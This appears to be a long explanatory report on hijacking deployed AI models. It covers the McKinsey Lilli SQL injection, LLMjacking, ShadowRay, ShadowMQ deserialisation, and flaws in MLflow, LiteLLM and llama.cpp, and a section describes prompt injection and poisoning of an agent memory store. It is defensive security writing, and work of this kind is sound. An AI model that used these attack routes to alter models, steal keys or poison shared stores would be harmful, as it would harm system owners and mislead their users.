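# Model hijacking: how deployed AI models are taken over through configuration and code flaws, and what follows when the model is a recommender

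## What model hijacking means and where a deployed model can be seized

Model hijacking means gaining control, without the owner's authorisation, over what a deployed model does or what people use it for. A deployed model is a trained model in live use, together with the software and settings that run it. Companies use such models to answer customers, screen payments and choose the posts or products each visitor sees. Attackers mostly get in through ordinary weaknesses. Some systems have a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves them open even though their code works as designed, such as a database that requires no password. Others have a flaw in the code itself. Publicly recorded flaws have an identifier called a CVE.

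Attackers who hijack a model break in using conventional hacking methods, but their aim has changed. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, by Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Labs (2025), describes attackers moving from older goals, such as spreading through a company's network, to manipulating a model's outputs. Smith and Ingram add that attacking the system around a model is often more practical than the mathematical attacks on models that academics study, provided the attacker can get into the system.

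Breaking into a deployed model's platform is sometimes easy. In February 2026 CodeWall, a company that sells automated attack testing, used its software agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, 22 of the platform's interfaces required no login, and one of them had an SQL injection flaw, a decades-old kind of bug that lets part of a request act as a database command. Within two hours the agent could read and write the whole production database, which also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user's message. An attacker with that access could have rewritten the instructions behind the answers that tens of thousands of consultants rely on.

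CodeWall says it only verified the access, so this was a potential hijacking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*, McKinsey confirmed the flaw, said it fixed it within hours, and reported no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. CodeWall, which has a product to sell, is the source for the details of what the agent reached.

### Three uses of the name

Security frameworks often describe this kind of takeover under other names. RAND's *Model Manipulation* covers attackers who alter, replace or steal a model, and lists stolen credentials, misconfigurations and insiders among their routes. OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats*, part of an open guide by security practitioners, calls changing a live model's parameters "direct runtime model poisoning". The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) classifies code execution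 and unauthorised system access under "model or agentic system manipulation".

Machine-learning researchers have used "model hijacking" in a narrower sense since Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to poisoning a model's training data so that the model secretly learns a second task chosen by the attacker. Later papers kept the term but varied the method. *CAMH* (2024) describes a scenario in which attackers spread such models through online marketplaces, and *Model for Peanuts* (2024) describes an attack that doesn't require access to the model's training.

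A third use is "LLMjacking", which means running someone else's large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, at their expense. The security company Sysdig coined the word, and its researcher Brucato (2024) described the first case in *LLMjacking*. The attackers broke into a system that ran a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework, and took the cloud credentials they found. Their script could test credentials against ten AI services. Brucato concluded that they meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid.

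His estimate of the damage, over $46,000 a day, is a worst case. He took an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and assumed that the thief used the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute, all day, in four cloud regions:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

Real bills have since gone higher. According to David's *LLMjacking* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and some whose total reached $1 million. Business Standard (2026) reported that the security firm CrowdStrike found LLMjacking to be the past year's most frequent "impact" technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

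LLMjacking fits the second half of the definition because the thief decides what the model is used for. But the thief does not change the model, and everyone else gets the same answers as before, unless the thief uses up the quota and the owner gets no answers. If the stolen credentials also permit changes to the model or its settings, they can lead to a deeper takeover.

### One request through the serving stack

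OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* has the maxim "The model is not the system." Suppose, for example, that a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether she can return a pair of boots. The serving stack is all the software between her question and the answer, and an intruder can take control of it at several points.

Her question arrives at a gateway, a service that holds access keys and passes requests to a model. An intruder who controls the gateway can steal the keys, read the traffic, or send the questions to a different model. Brucato found signs that the LLMjackers themselves used an open-source gateway, which lets thieves sell access to a pool of stolen accounts without revealing the keys to the buyers.

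The shop's application then combines the system prompt, the returns policy from a database, and the customer's question into the text the model reads. Someone who can edit the stored policy controls what the assistant tells every customer about returns. Editing the system prompt has a wider effect, because it governs how the assistant handles every subject. In other systems the equivalent setting is a number, such as the score above which a fraud detector blocks a payment. An intruder who raises that threshold lets bad payments through even though the model still scores them as suspicious.

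The assembled text goes to the inference server, the program that loads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and uses them to compute its outputs. An intruder here can alter the weights in memory, substitute another model or copy the weights. According to OWASP AI Exchange, a thief can also use a stolen copy to practise attacks without meeting the owner's rate limits or monitoring.

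The server fetches its weights from a model registry, which stores models by name and version. An attacker who can replace a file in the registry doesn't need to break into the server, because the server will fetch the replacement itself. Public repositories have the same weakness. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a trusted maintainer's account and uploads an altered model containing malicious code to a widely used repository. Loading the model can run that code and give the attacker control of the machine.

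The answer passes through output filters, which might remove abuse or private data, before it reaches the customer. An intruder who switches the filters off exposes whatever they would have removed. Rewriting them lets the intruder change the answer after the model produces it, which looks the same to the customer as a change to the model.

These points also differ in how easily an owner would notice a change. Checking that the weights are the original ones would catch a swapped file in the registry, but it would miss an intruder's edits to the prompt, returns policy or threshold, because those edits leave the weights intact.

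### Four levels of access

How much an intruder can do at any of these points depends on the level of access.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Effect on the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Send requests and receive answers, as a user does | Limited to the answers that the attacker's own requests produce |
| Read | See weights, settings, keys or stored conversations | None directly |
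| Write | Change a file, database entry or setting | Can change the answers for everyone |
| Execute | Run commands on a machine in the stack | Usually the same as write access, and often more |

The first level matches what NIST, the US standards institute, calls *query access*, the ability to send queries to a trained model and get its outputs. NIST's taxonomy (2025) also lists other capabilities, including control of a model's parameters and of the learning algorithm's source code. It leaves attacks on the platforms that run models to traditional cybersecurity, which is the source of the other three levels.

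Controlling a model's behaviour usually takes write access. The model's answers to other users depend on its weights, its settings, the data it receives and the code around it, so an attacker has to change one of these to change the answers. An attacker who can execute code normally has write access too, because their commands run with the permissions of the program they broke into. An inference server holds the weights in memory, so an intruder there may be able to alter them even if the file on disk is read-only. Good isolation limits what an intruder can change, since they may control one program and reach nothing else.

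But an attacker can have write access without being able to run any code. In the Lilli case, the flaw gave access to the database that held the instructions. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a commentary on the case, counts 95 writable system prompts and notes that an attacker could have poisoned responses across the firm without changing any code.

Attackers can also use one level of access to gain another. With read access, they may find a key that lets them write. If the model keeps learning from its users, query access can slowly become a kind of write access, as nccdavid (2024) explains in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that took in enough malicious messages to start sending malicious replies to ordinary users.

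### Recommenders

A recommender chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as posts, products or investments. It gives each candidate a ranking score and puts the highest scores at the top. Its serving stack resembles the shop assistant's, but many of its important settings are numbers, such as how much a likely purchase counts compared with a likely click. Changing one of these can reorder every user's list at once. The change is also hard to see from outside, because the recommender can go on showing real posts and products in a different order, and users have no correct order to compare it with. A chatbot with a rewritten prompt, by contrast, may say something odd enough for a user to report.

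### Whose authorisation counts

When an outsider changes a model without permission, it is clearly hijacking. This is true even if the owner forgot to set a password, because a missing password doesn't give anyone permission. Security testers are harder to classify. CodeWall says its agent chose McKinsey partly because the firm had a public policy on reporting flaws, yet the AI Incident Database describes the agent's access as unauthorised.

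Insiders often have all the technical permission they need to hijack a model. An engineer at the shop may have a password that lets her edit the assistant's system prompt at any time, but if the shop requires a colleague to review every change and she skips the review, she has hijacked the model. Authorisation here means permission under the organisation's rules about who may change the model, so an organisation without such rules will struggle to say which of its employees' changes were hijackings.

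Whether an owner can hijack its own model is disputed. On a plain reading it cannot, because an owner always has its own permission. Users and governments may still argue that an owner had no right to make a particular change. French prosecutors, for example, have opened a judicial investigation into the social platform X over alleged abuse of algorithms, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Better passwords and patches cannot resolve such a dispute, because it concerns the owner's obligations to other people.

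It can also be unclear who owns the assistant. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, when a company rents a hosted model, the supplier runs the model and its serving infrastructure, while the customer stays responsible for its own prompts, retrieved data and permissions. Which organisation must authorise a change to the assistant therefore depends on the part being changed.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

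Some writers also use "hijacking" for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which can make a model do things its owner forbids. *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* (2025) proposes "AI hijacking" as a better name for prompt injection. *Model hijacking*, a glossary entry from the security vendor Straiker, groups prompt injection against AI agents with LLMjacking and poisoned training data.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections work differently, through the model's inputs. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model drops its safety restrictions. In a prompt injection, the model treats an attacker's text as instructions, and that text may be in a document that somebody else asked the model to read. nccdavid attributes prompt injection to the lack of separation between data and code in current models. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) distinguishes the two attacks by their extent, saying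 that a prompt injection usually aims at a harmful or incorrect output from one query, while a jailbreak tries to dismantle the safety mechanisms entirely. Both leave the weights, settings and software as the owner set them, and the next user normally gets an unchanged model.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, treats prompt injection as a separate attack from code injection, which hides code in a model file.

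The distinction matters because the remedies differ. McKinsey could close its open interfaces within a day or so of the report, but prompt injection has no comparable patch. In 2024, nccdavid described it as difficult to fix.

Some attacks begin with an ordinary message and become hijacking. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a customer-support system whose AI agents share a store of product knowledge. An attacker sends a support request containing a made-up returns policy, and one agent saves a summary of it to the store. Other agents then quote the false policy to other customers until someone finds the entry and deletes it. The attacker had only query access, but the agent that saved the summary had write access. Once the false policy is in the store, the attacker controls what the system tells other people, which meets the definition of hijacking.

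## Exposed services and missing access controls

Many tools that run AI models are suited to a research group's own network, where everyone who can connect is a colleague. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, describe a recurring pattern in which developers assume a trusted network and leave whoever installs the software to provide one. Without one, they write, an open server is "the predictable default outcome". *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) adds that much of this software is young, changes quickly and runs outside hardened production environments.

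### How a service ends up open

Whether strangers can reach a server program depends partly on which network interfaces it listens on. A program that listens only on the loopback interface accepts connections only from its own machine, while one that listens on every interface accepts them from any machine that can reach it. If the program's machine has a public address and no firewall, any machine on the internet can connect.

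Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, listens on the loopback interface by default, but SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* notes that changing a single setting exposes it. Owners have a good reason to change that setting, because colleagues on other machines can't use the model otherwise. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that Ollama's documentation for multi-user set-ups uses the open setting. According to Zenity Labs, a security research group, Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can connect can use it.

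Other tools have different defaults. Zenity Labs reports that LangServe, which turns language-model programs into web services, leaves some of its interfaces public. It also reports that owners of the gateway LiteLLM have to set up a login by hand and may use keys that are easy to guess. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, requires a login from the start, but owners often misconfigure it and leave it open.

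An API key is a secret string that identifies the account a model provider should charge, and the provider can't tell the rightful holder from a thief. If a company uses one key in all its programs, a leak in any of them exposes it. Some developers handle the key so carelessly that their customers can extract it. Gao, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that 25.6% of the iPhone and iPad apps they tested leaked keys for language models.

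Cloud roles can turn a small intrusion into a large one. A role is a set of permissions that a company attaches to a rented machine so that programs there can read files or start other machines without a password. An intruder who runs code on the machine can use the role too. A role limited to one folder of data gives the intruder only that folder, but if the company gave the machine administrator rights to save time, the intruder may be able to replace the models in storage and read the keys to other systems.

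### From a reachable server to a controlled model

Strangers find exposed services quickly. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran imitations of nine self-hosted AI tools on one server for eight weeks, from May to July 2026, without advertising them. The first probes arrived within hours. In total, the server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, many of which belonged to known internet-scanning services. About 71% of the addresses sent only one request, and 64% of the requests asked only for the front page or the list of available models. Most visitors were therefore checking what was available. Hammouchi and Lenzini caution that a single server can't show how common attacks are elsewhere.

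If the service has no login, the interface determines what a visitor can do. An interface that only answers questions gives the visitor query access, so they can use the model at the owner's expense. Many interfaces also accept management commands. Ollama's, for example, accepts requests to download new models.

Leaving a notebook server open is worse. Researchers use notebooks such as Jupyter to write and run code in a web browser, so if the server has no password, anyone who can reach it can run commands immediately.

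An experiment tracker such as MLflow records training runs and the models they produced, and can also serve as the model registry. Read access to a tracker may give an intruder models, data and credentials. Write access could let the intruder change which version of a model the inference server loads next. A vector database carries a similar risk because it holds the documents that an assistant looks up, which may include the shop's returns policy.

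From there the intruder controls either the model or the machine it runs on. *Securing the AI Agent* lists what an intruder can gain from an inference server that requires no login: expensive computing time, copies of the model, the chance to poison it and, in workflow tools that can run code, control of the host.

A service that is open only to a company's internal network can still be attacked by any employee or by anyone who has broken into one laptop on that network. At the hedge fund Two Sigma, for instance, employees had write access to a database of trading-model parameters.

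### ShadowRay

Attackers have followed this chain many times against Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users. Users send programs to Ray's job interface, and Ray runs them on the cluster. Until late 2025, Ray had no built-in login for that interface, so anyone who could reach it could run any program they chose.

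In 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, missing authentication (now CVE-2023-48022), remained in the version with the other fixes, according to Bishop Fox's advisory (2023).

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why Ray had no login. Ray is built to run code that users submit, so anyone who can reach the job interface is supposed to be able to run any program. Anyscale drew the security boundary around the whole cluster and told users to keep untrusted machines outside it. It therefore did not consider the missing login "a vulnerability, or even a bug". Anyscale also feared that users would trust a built-in login too much and fail to secure the network. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of security.

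Bishop Fox objected that administrators could not give users different permissions. SecurityWeek reported that even with Ray's encrypted-connection checks switched on, an administrator could not limit someone to read-only access to the dashboard, the web page from which users control the cluster.

A second objection was about how people installed Ray. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* says that ready-made set-up files made the dashboard listen on every network interface, and that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, encouraged users to expose the dashboard. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the job interface. Anyscale's reasoning holds for a cluster on a closed network, where a login would add little, but it is much weaker if Ray's official instructions lead users to open the network.

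NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is still labeled "disputed". Many scanning tools ignore disputed entries, according to Oligo, so security teams that relied on those tools got no warning.

According to MITRE's *ShadowRay*, the first campaign ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and had victims in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other sectors. The attackers sent jobs to open clusters as a legitimate user would. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, and its earliest evidence of an attack is from 5 September 2023, before the flaw was public.

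Those clusters gave the attackers several ways to hijack a model. They held live AI workloads, passwords for production databases and tokens for OpenAI accounts. They also held tokens for Hugging Face, a public repository of models, which would have let the attackers overwrite the owners' models there. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights and had access to the owner's cloud account. Oligo instead saw the attackers mine cryptocurrency, steal scrambled passwords and install backdoors so that they could return. They seem to have been more interested in the graphics processors (GPUs) than in the models. Oligo estimated that the compromised machines were worth almost a billion dollars, but that figure doesn't measure anyone's losses.

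A new group began a second wave of attacks, possibly as early as September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the group used Ray's own scheduling functions to run its software on every machine in a cluster, then used those machines to find and infect other clusters. The attackers used only about 60% of the processing power to avoid notice, and shut down rival miners. They also used some clusters to attack websites. After the code-hosting site GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025, they moved to GitHub within days. When GitHub blocked them, they opened another account in two hours.

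One victim had a cluster of more than a thousand machines that would cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, the attackers could reach 240 gigabytes of source code, models and data. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work for Oligo, say attackers could have stolen the custom models on some machines. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, but much of its evidence comes from the compromised clusters' job histories, which recorded what the attackers ran.

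Anyscale added authentication to Ray two years after promising it. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) announced a secret token that every machine and user of a cluster must present. Ray 2.52, released that November, left the feature off by default. VulnCheck, a security firm, registered this unsafe default as a new vulnerability but withdrew the record within a week. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, and the record conflicted with the existing one. On that view, an open Ray cluster is a misconfiguration by whoever installed it.

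Listening only on the loopback interface isn't always enough to protect a service. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could get past a faulty check and make a developer's browser pass commands to a copy of Ray on the same laptop. Ray 2.52 fixed the check, and a token would also have stopped the attack. In August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

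Ray 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, turns the login on by default for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. But according to Ray's documentation, an owner who starts a cluster by hand without first creating a token still gets an open cluster, along with a warning. From version 2.61, every cluster will require a token unless its owner opts out. Older versions will probably be in use for years. Versions before 2.59 made up more than half of Ray's downloads in the quarter to late October, according to the download tracker pepy.tech, although 2.59 had been out for only three weeks by then.

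Everyone who uses the cluster shares the same token, and it never expires, so anyone who copies it has full access until the owner replaces it.

### How many services are exposed

Several groups have tried to count open AI services. The academic study *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) searched the internet for 15 kinds of language-model software. SentinelLABS, a security company's research group, worked with Censys, which continuously scans the internet, to track Ollama servers for 293 days. Cisco ran a smaller search for Ollama using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Lumelsky and Elbaz also used Shodan to count Ray servers.

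| Source | What it counted | Date published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | Public services across 15 frameworks | May 2025 | 320,102 |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | Ray servers exposed to the internet | November 2025 | More than 230,000 |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama servers seen at least once in 293 days | January 2026 | 175,108 |
| Cisco | Exposed Ollama servers | Not stated | Over 1,100, about 20% of them hosting models open to unauthorised use |

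These totals can't be added together, because the same server may appear in more than one of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that some of the servers in the Ray total are decoys. They also call the growth tenfold, which doesn't fit the "a few thousand" they give for early 2024.

SentinelLABS gives the most detailed breakdown of its total, which was 175,108 Ollama servers. It saw 36% of them exactly once, while a core of about 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. That core is a better starting point than the full total for estimating how many servers an attacker could depend on. A narrower group of 5,000 had advanced capabilities and was online 87% of the time on average.

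Many of the owners are probably private individuals. In one classification, 56% of the servers were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, though in another, telecom networks and large cloud companies each had 32%. China had just over 30% of the servers, according to The Hacker News (2026). SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for 16–19% of the servers, which makes it hard to warn their owners.

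Over 48% of these servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model run functions in other software. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk in its data, because a stranger who can talk to such a model may be able to make it act on other systems or fetch private documents.

None of the counts measures how many production models are open to takeover. A reachable server may be a student's computer, an abandoned test or a security researcher's decoy. It may require a login, or it may be open but used only by its owner. Judging by Cisco's 20%, the number can fall sharply once a researcher checks whether each server is hosting anything.

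The counts also leave out many systems with large audiences. A shopping site's recommender normally runs inside the company's network, where an internet scan can't detect it, even if every engineer there can edit its settings. A search for Ollama or Ray would also have missed McKinsey's Lilli, because Lilli's open interfaces belonged to a custom web application. The censuses are good evidence that insecure defaults lead to many insecure servers, but they are of little use for judging the security of any particular bank, shop or social network.

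### The trade in stolen access

LLMjacking is the simplest way to profit from these weaknesses, because the thief only has to use the model. Thieves mainly get access through stolen keys to the leading commercial models or through open servers running smaller models that anyone can download.

Criminals gather keys from leaky apps and from compromised machines such as the Ray clusters, and some have built tools to do it. Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded 601 requests to their imitation LiteLLM gateway from three addresses, each carrying a program designed to search the machine for credentials, including keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud and many other services. A gateway is an obvious place to look because it often holds keys for several model providers. A second version of the program arrived three days after the first and covered more cloud services, so somebody was still developing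 it.

Visitors to the fake Ollama server mostly asked for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, including versions of Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen. Hammouchi and Lenzini take this as a sign that the visitors wanted cheap computing capacity more than the most capable models. They add that a fake Ollama server would attract such requests anyway, because people normally run small models on Ollama.

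Not all buyers are criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, describes a commercial market in discounted access to leading models. Providers block some countries, including places with many AI researchers, and official prices can be too high for students and small research groups. The providers' terms forbid reselling keys, but a reseller may have paid for the account it shares, so the market's size can't be used to estimate how much access is stolen. Some sellers also misstate which model buyers are getting.

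A thief who uses a stolen key runs up the owner's bill with the provider, while one who uses an open server takes the owner's electricity and computing time. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an Nvidia A100, a GPU common in AI work, at $3 to $4 an hour, so a thief who occupied one for a year would use about $26,000 to $35,000 worth of computing. SentinelLABS notes that attackers can also send malicious traffic through an open server in someone's home, which makes the traffic appear to come from an ordinary household.

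## Flaws in the code that serves models

A login and a firewall protect a server only if the code behind them works. Some flaws let strangers past the login, and others give ordinary users far more power than the owner intended. The worst allow remote code execution, which lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine over a network. On an inference server or a gateway, this often lets them change what the model does.

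Security researchers rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which 9 or more is critical. The score reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, but not whether anyone has exploited it. For many flaws, the only evidence that an attack works is a proof of concept, a demonstration by researchers.

### Memory errors: llama.cpp

llama.cpp is an open-source program that runs language models on laptops, workstations and private servers. Its developers wrote it in C and C++, languages that leave many memory checks to the programmer. If a program writes to a memory address without checking that the address lies inside the area it has reserved, it can overwrite something else. Usually it just crashes. But an attacker who can choose the address and the data may be able to change which instructions run next, and so take over the program.

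The flaw CVE-2026-137567 is in llama.cpp's optional RPC server, which lets several machines run one model together. The machines send each other tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights and intermediate results. One command makes the server copy a tensor to a given place in memory. The server normally checks that the destination is inside the right area, but it skips the check if the destination tensor has zero elements, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*. An attacker can use this to copy data outside that area. The server also reveals the memory addresses that the attacker needs, according to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026).

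The RPC server has no login, so anyone who can reach it over the network can crash it and may be able to run code on it. ThreatRoundup lists a severity of 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, while Faisal gives 9.8, probably under an older version. The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657, and b12658 fixes it. Faisal writes that, as of 27 November 2026, nobody had reported an attack or published a proof of concept.

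Most people who use llama.cpp were probably never at risk, because they run it on one machine and don't need the RPC server. The maintainers had already called the server "fragile and insecure" in the documentation and told users never to run it on an open network. Like Ray's developers, they relied on users to provide a trusted network, but Faisal points out that internal networks are often broader than their operators realise.

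The RPC server had a very similar flaw earlier in the year. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes how versions before b8492 skipped every bounds check on a tensor if one of its fields was zero, which let an attacker read and write any of the program's memory. In both cases the developers had written a check, but an unusual value bypassed it. Ordinary testing rarely finds such gaps because there is normally no reason to copy an empty tensor. According to Faisal, the November flaw was the third critical one in the RPC server in about five weeks.

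These flaws matter for hijacking because the RPC server works on part of a running model, so an attacker may be able to alter the weights in memory without touching the file on disk. Another flaw disclosed at the same time, CVE-2026-137057, is in llama-server, the program that most owners use to answer requests. It lets an attacker make the program hang and run out of memory, which is less useful to a hijacker because it cuts off users' access to the model without giving the attacker control over it.

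### Unsafe deserialisation: ShadowMQ

Large models often run across several programs or machines that exchange data. The sender turns an object into a string of bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the object from it, a step called deserialisation. Python's built-in tool for this, pickle, can run code while it rebuilds an object. This is safe if every message comes from a trusted program, but an attacker who can send messages can hide commands in one, and the receiver will run them. Some model files are dangerous to load for the same reason.

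In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security found this fault in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, over connections that required no login. It used a ZeroMQ convenience function to pass each message straight to pickle, without checking that the message contained only data, so anyone who could connect could run code on the server.

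Oligo then found almost the same code in other inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Developers had copied it from one project to the next. The vulnerable file in SGLang, for example, begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both projects for its Max Server. Oligo says this happened because open-source AI developers often borrow from each other to keep up and the documentation for the ZeroMQ function rarely mentions the danger, not because the developers were careless. AI coding tools can also spread the fault, because they tend to repeat common examples whether or not those are safe.

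| Software | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data (October 2024) |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a new, safe engine the default (May 2025) |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format (June 2025) |
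| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | No fix |

Some of these fixes are stronger than others. Replacing pickle removes the flaw, but Nvidia's check keeps strangers out only as long as the key stays secret. The flaw in vLLM may return if an owner switches back to the old engine.

Scorers disagreed about the severity of the Llama Stack flaw, rating it 6.3 and 9.3 (The Hacker News, 2025). Oligo reports a score of 9.3 for TensorRT-LLM. It recorded demonstrations of remote code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported no attacks. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and says that some clearly belonged to production inference servers. The total is a poor estimate of how many AI systems were vulnerable, because plenty of software unrelated to AI also uses ZeroMQ.

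The same kind of fault appeared a year later in LMCache, which stores a language model's intermediate results so that servers can reuse them. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that attackers could run code without logging in if the owner had set one of LMCache's servers to listen on an address that other machines can reach. No fix existed when the article appeared. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists 0.5.6 as the first version without the flaw.

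### Server-side request forgery: MLflow

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly. The most valuable target is often the cloud metadata service, which a rented machine contacts at an internal address to get temporary credentials for its cloud role. If the attacker can make a program on the machine fetch that address and return the reply, the attacker gets the credentials.

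MLflow, the experiment tracker that many companies also use as a model registry, can send webhooks, which are automatic messages to an address the user chooses. Its test function sends a trial message and shows the user the reply. According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-64849, MLflow checks this address but then follows any redirect from it without checking where the redirect leads. An attacker can therefore supply an ordinary outside address that redirects MLflow to the metadata service. MLflow also looks up the site's name again after the check, and by then the attacker may have pointed it at an internal address.

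The flaw scores 9.3 in MITRE's record, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity. By itself, it mostly gives an attacker read access. But the stolen credentials give the attacker the permissions of the machine's cloud role, which may include replacing models in storage.

According to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, the security firm WatchTowr warned that attackers were using the MLflow flaw to reach metadata services and steal cloud credentials. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August 2026 and gave federal agencies two weeks to install the fix, version 3.15.0. The warning concerns stolen credentials, so it is not evidence that anyone altered a model.

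How exposed an MLflow server was depended largely on its owner's settings. SecurityWeek reports that MLflow's default server leaves the webhook functions open to anyone. Rapid7 notes that the flaw does not get an attacker past MLflow's login, so if the owner had switched the login on, only people with valid accounts could exploit it.

MLflow's developers had already tried to close this route. *PYSEC-2026-2219* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, says versions before 3.9.0 sent webhooks to any address a logged-in user supplied, and rates that earlier flaw 7.1. SecurityWeek says version 3.10.0 added a protection, but attackers could bypass it.

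### Gateway faults: LiteLLM

The LiteLLM gateway passes requests to model providers and can also connect models to outside tools through the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some of these tools are programs on the gateway's machine, which LiteLLM starts by running a command. In CVE-2026-42271, two functions for previewing a tool connection ran whatever command the user's request contained, according to PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Command Injection Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-42271)*.

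The flaw scores 8.7, just short of critical, probably because an attacker needs a valid login. One of several ways around that requirement is a separate flaw, CVE-2026-48710, in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM is built on. The flaw is in how Starlette checked the part of a web request that names the site, and in some set-ups it lets a request past LiteLLM's login. PointGuard AI gives the two flaws together the maximum score of 10. CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit* reports that researchers at the security firm Horizon3.ai confirmed the combination works without credentials, and adds that owners have to update both programs.

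The security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted the example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). If such a gateway also runs an old version of LiteLLM, anyone can use that key to exploit a flaw that officially requires a login.

Wiz also ran decoy AI services for 90 days. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes how intruders used CVE-2026-42271 to install cryptocurrency miners on the decoys. They also searched the gateway's memory for its master key and checked which models it could reach. Some tried single-character access tokens to exploit a second flaw, CVE-2026-59822, which let a request with any token at all reach the gateway's MCP tools.

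Version 1.83.7 of LiteLLM fixes the command flaw, and version 1.84.0 fixes the token flaw. Bifrost, a competing gateway, had a comparable flaw. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026), attackers could run commands on Bifrost if its owner had disabled the management login. Bifrost version 2.1.0 fixes this flaw.

### What intruders did inside a real gateway

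Decoys show what attackers try, but they hold no real company's keys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes break-ins that Microsoft investigated at three working AI systems, one of them a LiteLLM gateway. In the LiteLLM case, Microsoft is highly confident that the intruders got in through the exposed gateway. It considers the evidence consistent with the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws but has not confirmed that the intruders used the two together.

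The intruders first read the gateway's environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Programs often receive their passwords and keys this way. The intruders picked out the model providers' keys, the master key, and the address and password of the gateway's database. They used a download tool to send these to their own server and had two others ready in case it failed.

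Next they installed software disguised as a system service. It surveyed the machine, looked for rival cryptocurrency miners and deleted the scheduled tasks that would have restarted them. The intruders then prepared the processor for mining.

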